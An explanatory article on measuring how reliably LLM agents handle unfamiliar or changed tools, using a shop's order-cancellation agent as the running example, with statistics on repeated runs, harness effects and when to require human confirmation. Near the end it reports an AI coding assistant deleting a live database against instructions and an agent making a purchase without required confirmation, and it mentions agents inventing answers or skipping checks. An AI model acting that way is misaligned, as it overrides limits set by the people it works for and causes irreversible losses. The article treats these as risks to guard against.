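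Forcing the model to choose a name from the list sometimes works better than PA-Tool. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%, compared with 55.2% for PA-Tool. But it also lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's score for recognising when no tool was suitable, from 83.6% to 60.9%.

Larger models usually gain less from renaming, and some gain nothing. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, fell from 75.2% to 74.3% on RoTBench. Renaming also lowered some models' scores on MetaTool requests that needed several tools, from 77.7% to 72.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and from 81.5% to 77.1% for GPT-4.1-nano.

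Because PA-Tool works from descriptions, it can give a tool the same name even after the provider renames it. It can't help if the description is wrong or if the tool starts to behave differently without notice. A new name can also leave out a useful detail. If PA-Tool shortened `cancel_all_orders` to `cancel_orders`, the model could more easily confuse it with `cancel_order`. Someone at the shop should therefore review the new names of any tools that change records.

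## Estimating reliability on unfamiliar tools

An agent that has overfitted to its training tools is less reliable than its test score suggests, because the test probably used the same tools. The shop may not notice for months, since its agent could answer thousands of delivery questions correctly before mishandling the first request that needs a new returns tool. Before relying on the agent, the shop should estimate how often whole tasks will fail and which tools will cause the failures.

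### From single steps to whole tasks

If a task has *n* steps and each one succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. A ten-step task succeeds 82% of the time when each step is 98% reliable, but only 60% of the time when each step is 95% reliable.

Suppose an agent gets 98% of its steps right with familiar tools and 95% with unseen ones. A test that scored each step separately would show a drop of only 3 points, but the failure rate on ten-step tasks would more than double, from 18% to 40%. To complete 95% of ten-step tasks, the agent would have to get 99.5% of its steps right.

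The formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, so it underestimates an agent that reads error messages and corrects its calls. It also assumes that mistakes are independent, although one misread result can cause errors in all the later steps.

### When one schema causes most of the errors

Assuming that calls fail independently is especially inaccurate with unfamiliar tools, because an agent that misreads a schema will probably misuse that tool every time. Suppose the shop has 20 tools, and the agent uses 19 of them correctly but always fails with the other one. If it calls them all equally often, 95% of its calls are right. The table shows how this could affect tasks with ten calls.

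| Where the errors fall | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| At random, in 5% of all calls | 60% |
| On one tool, when each task calls a single tool ten times | 95% |
| On one tool, when each task calls ten different tools | 50% |

In the last row, half of all possible combinations of ten tools include the faulty one.

An agent that has misread the schema will also repeat its mistake when it retries, whereas a second attempt at a failed call would succeed 95% of the time if errors were random. A second copy of the same model, brought in to check the work, may well misread the schema too. The shop therefore can't work out its risk from the accuracy per call, and has to run whole tasks and sort the results by tool.

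### What repeated runs measure

A single run can't show whether an agent always completes a task or does so only half the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises researchers for often reporting success rates from a single run and rarely stating how many runs they used.

There are two common ways to summarise repeated runs. The measure pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, which suits a programmer who can test several answers and keep the one that works. A customer gets only one answer, so *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If *c* of *n* recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for a task is

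pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

*AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Its pass@8 is 100%, while its pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, which is too pessimistic. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The pass^8 estimate is correct on average over many sets of ten runs, but such estimates vary widely when *k* (here 8) is close to *n* (here 10). One more success would have raised it to 20%. A tester should therefore make *n* much larger than *k*, for instance by running each task 20 times to estimate pass^5.

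The runs also have to start from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formula is valid if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. If the first run cancels order 1042, the order must be restored before the second run.

### The tool that always fails

Repeated runs can still hide a faulty tool if the tester reports only a summary. Suppose two agents each handle five kinds of request, each needing a different tool. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time with every tool. Agent B also averages 80% across the tools, but it always succeeds with four of them and never with the fifth, `cancel_order`.

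| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Success in all five attempts (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Success with the worst tool | 80% | 0% |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)² for a task with success rate *p*. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent B therefore gets a perfect consistency score even though it fails every time a customer tries to cancel an order.

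B may still be the better agent to deploy, because the shop can send every cancellation to a member of staff, while A's failures could happen anywhere. But the shop can do this only if it has looked at the results for each tool separately. The average could be even more misleading in real use. If only 2% of customers wanted to cancel, B's average success would be 98%, even though it failed every cancellation.

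*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing agents across many tasks with a variance analysis, which can show whether one agent's apparent advantage depends on particular tasks. For a few dozen tools, a table with one row per tool shows much the same thing.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If it succeeds in all *n* independent runs, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the *f* that solves

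(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

After five clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. After 20, it could be as high as 14%, and it takes about 300 clean runs to lower that upper limit to 1%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly notes that a task with no recorded successes may still have a success rate above zero.

These runs should cover different requests, since 300 repetitions of one question about order 1042 would show very little about other uses of `get_order`.

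### How far the problem persists in current models

Most of the controlled experiments on unseen tools used models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Researchers can't easily repeat them with the strongest commercial models because they don't know which tools were in those models' training data. They can still alter a tool and see how the change affects the model's performance.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026. They ran each model five times on each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants. In one experiment on the airline tasks, they changed argument names (for example, from `reservation_id` to `reservationId`), changed date and time formats, and wrapped each result in an extra layer of JSON. Most models lost little or no accuracy.

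The new names in this experiment were easy to recognise, and τ-bench has been public since 2024, so the original tools were probably familiar to the models. The result is good evidence that current models can handle small changes of format. The experiment didn't test whether they would detect a change in what a familiar tool does.

The same models also lost little accuracy in a test with tool failures, but they would have received an error in only about 2% of calls. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls. According to their published pseudocode, the test program then retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries.

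Many models did worse when Rabanser and colleagues reworded requests the way people type, with abbreviations, typing errors and sentence fragments. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even with the sampling temperature set to zero where possible. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

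Scores with large sets of real tools have risen much faster. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools, and each task includes plausible tools that the agent doesn't need. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, reported 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, then the leader, and 44.5% for GPT-5. In October 2026, LLM Reference recorded 87.2%, plus or minus about 2 points, for Claude Fable 5.1 on Scale's leaderboard. The leaderboard's description of its method is dated April 2026, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but a change in method is unlikely to account for most of a 25-point rise.

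We can't tell how many of those 220 tools were unseen. The servers are real products and Scale has released the benchmark, so developers could have trained their models on the servers' documentation or on similar tasks. The score shows that a leading model can usually find and combine the right tools from a large collection. But the model still failed about one task in eight, too often for a shop that wants to leave cancellations entirely to the agent.

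Scores on long professional tasks are lower. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best entry, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of 122 tasks, and the next three entries were within about 3 points of it. With so few tasks, each score is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the ranking of the top four is unreliable. The tasks are hard for many reasons, and the scores don't show how many failures involved an unfamiliar tool.

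A new name is probably a minor problem for the strongest models. There is less evidence about changed meanings. An agent that performs well on average can still give different customers different results.

### Familiarity with the harness

Snorkel's leaderboard lists each model with its harness, the program around the model that supplies the prompt, stores the history and runs the tool calls. It pairs OpenAI's models with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code. A model may depend on a familiar harness just as it depends on familiar tools.

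OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is the clearest account from a developer of how the harness affects scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history became too long. It scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way and recommends that developers use the same settings.

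GPT-6 Astra showed a bigger gap between harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward its own notes, with an adapted one that preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapted one. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

The gap was slightly smaller for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. It scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's announcement, as quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

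These results are suggestive, but they don't measure dependence on familiar tools. The two harnesses may differ in more than their tool interfaces. The adapted one gives the model access to its earlier reasoning, which would help even if the model had never practised with that harness. Strands Agents reports a result that supports this simpler explanation. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Strands' own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%, and Anthropic presumably didn't train Opus 5 on that harness. However, Strands was testing its own product and may not have used the same games as the official test.

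ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which score is fairer. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that official scores avoid provider-specific settings so that models compete on equal terms. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but a shop choosing an agent needs the score for the harness it will use.

The choice of harness can reverse a comparison. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) collected scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%. In Anthropic's, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and GPT-5.5 about 81%. Each model scored higher in its own maker's report. Familiarity with the harness could explain this, but so could differences in effort settings or in how carefully each company tuned its tests.

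### Deciding on deployment

The shop can use the following procedure before it lets the agent work with unfamiliar tools.

1. Choose the model version, prompt, tool list and harness that customers will use, and test exactly that combination. Record all of it with every run, so that a later change in the results has a traceable cause.
2. Set the minimum acceptable results before running any tests, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends, and keep them separate. A high score for polite answers should not make up for wrong refunds. The shop might require 95% success for each tool that reads data, and no wrong cancellations in 300 varied runs.
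3. Build the tests from tools held out of training and from altered versions of familiar ones, with matched tasks as a control. Include rambling requests, look-alike tools, missing results, reversed dependencies and tasks that the agent should decline.
4. Run each task at least five times in a test copy of the shop's systems, and add runs wherever the results vary or a mistake would be expensive. Restore the data after every run.
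5. Check the order database after each run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, counts a run as successful only if it has exactly the required effects and no incorrect extra ones.
6. List the results by tool and read the trajectories of the failures. Look first for a tool that fails every time, then for valid calls with wrong values, invented answers after an error, and actions that skip a required check.
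7. Begin with tools that only read data. Let the agent change records with a person's confirmation, and remove that confirmation one tool at a time as the evidence builds up.

For the skipped checks in step 6, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines coverage as the share of required checks that ran in time, and advises reporting it separately for each kind of check. Suppose the agent's runs required 95 checks of a call's format, all of which ran, and five checks of an order's status before a cancellation, only one of which ran. Overall coverage would be 96%, but coverage for cancellations would be 20%. Coverage also doesn't measure how good the checks were.

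### When to retest

The shop should retest whenever a tool's schema changes, a similar tool joins the list, or the shop changes the model, the prompt or the harness. The application can detect schema changes by comparing each schema with a stored copy every day. Until the new tests are complete, any changed tool that can alter records should require confirmation again.

This comparison won't detect a change in a tool's behavior if its schema stays the same. To catch such changes, the shop can schedule a few calls with known answers, such as looking up a test order, and check the results. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating the full evaluation at regular intervals, because an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as its environment changes.

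After a change to one tool, the shop can usually rerun only the tasks that involve that tool or similar tools. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) judges the result with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose outcome changed. Suppose the shop reruns 100 tasks after an update. Twelve tasks that used to succeed in every run no longer do, and three that used to fail in at least one run now succeed in every run. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. The shop should investigate, starting with whether the twelve tasks have a tool in common.

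### Which actions need confirmation

Confirmation is worth its cost if

*f* × *L* > *k*,

where *f* is the probability that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *k* is the cost of asking. This assumes that the person who confirms will notice a mistake. Suppose a wrong cancellation costs the shop $40 and asking costs 30 cents. If 2% of the agent's cancellations were wrong, the expected loss would be 80 cents, so the shop should ask.

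With a new tool, the shop doesn't know *f* and should use the highest plausible value. After 20 clean runs, that value is 14%, which gives an expected loss of $5.60. After 300 clean runs, it is 1% and the expected loss is 40 cents, so asking is still worthwhile. A failed order lookup costs almost nothing, provided the agent checks that it has the right order before acting.

An average loss is a poor guide to rare disasters, so payments, refunds, deletions, messages to customers and anything else the shop can't undo should require confirmation regardless of the calculated result. Refunds need particular care because charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common rule violation that Rabanser and colleagues found in the τ-bench runs.

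The agent's stated confidence isn't a safe way to choose which actions to check. In the same study, recent models had become better at stating how often they succeed overall. They had also generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA.

The application has to enforce the confirmation, because an instruction in the prompt may not be enough. In two 2025 cases cited by Rabanser and colleagues, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's required confirmation. The shop's program should hold every call to `cancel_order` until someone approves it, and should take the details on the confirmation screen from the order database. If the agent has confused W-1042 with W-1024, its summary may repeat the mistake, but the customer will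 notice that the screen shows someone else's order.
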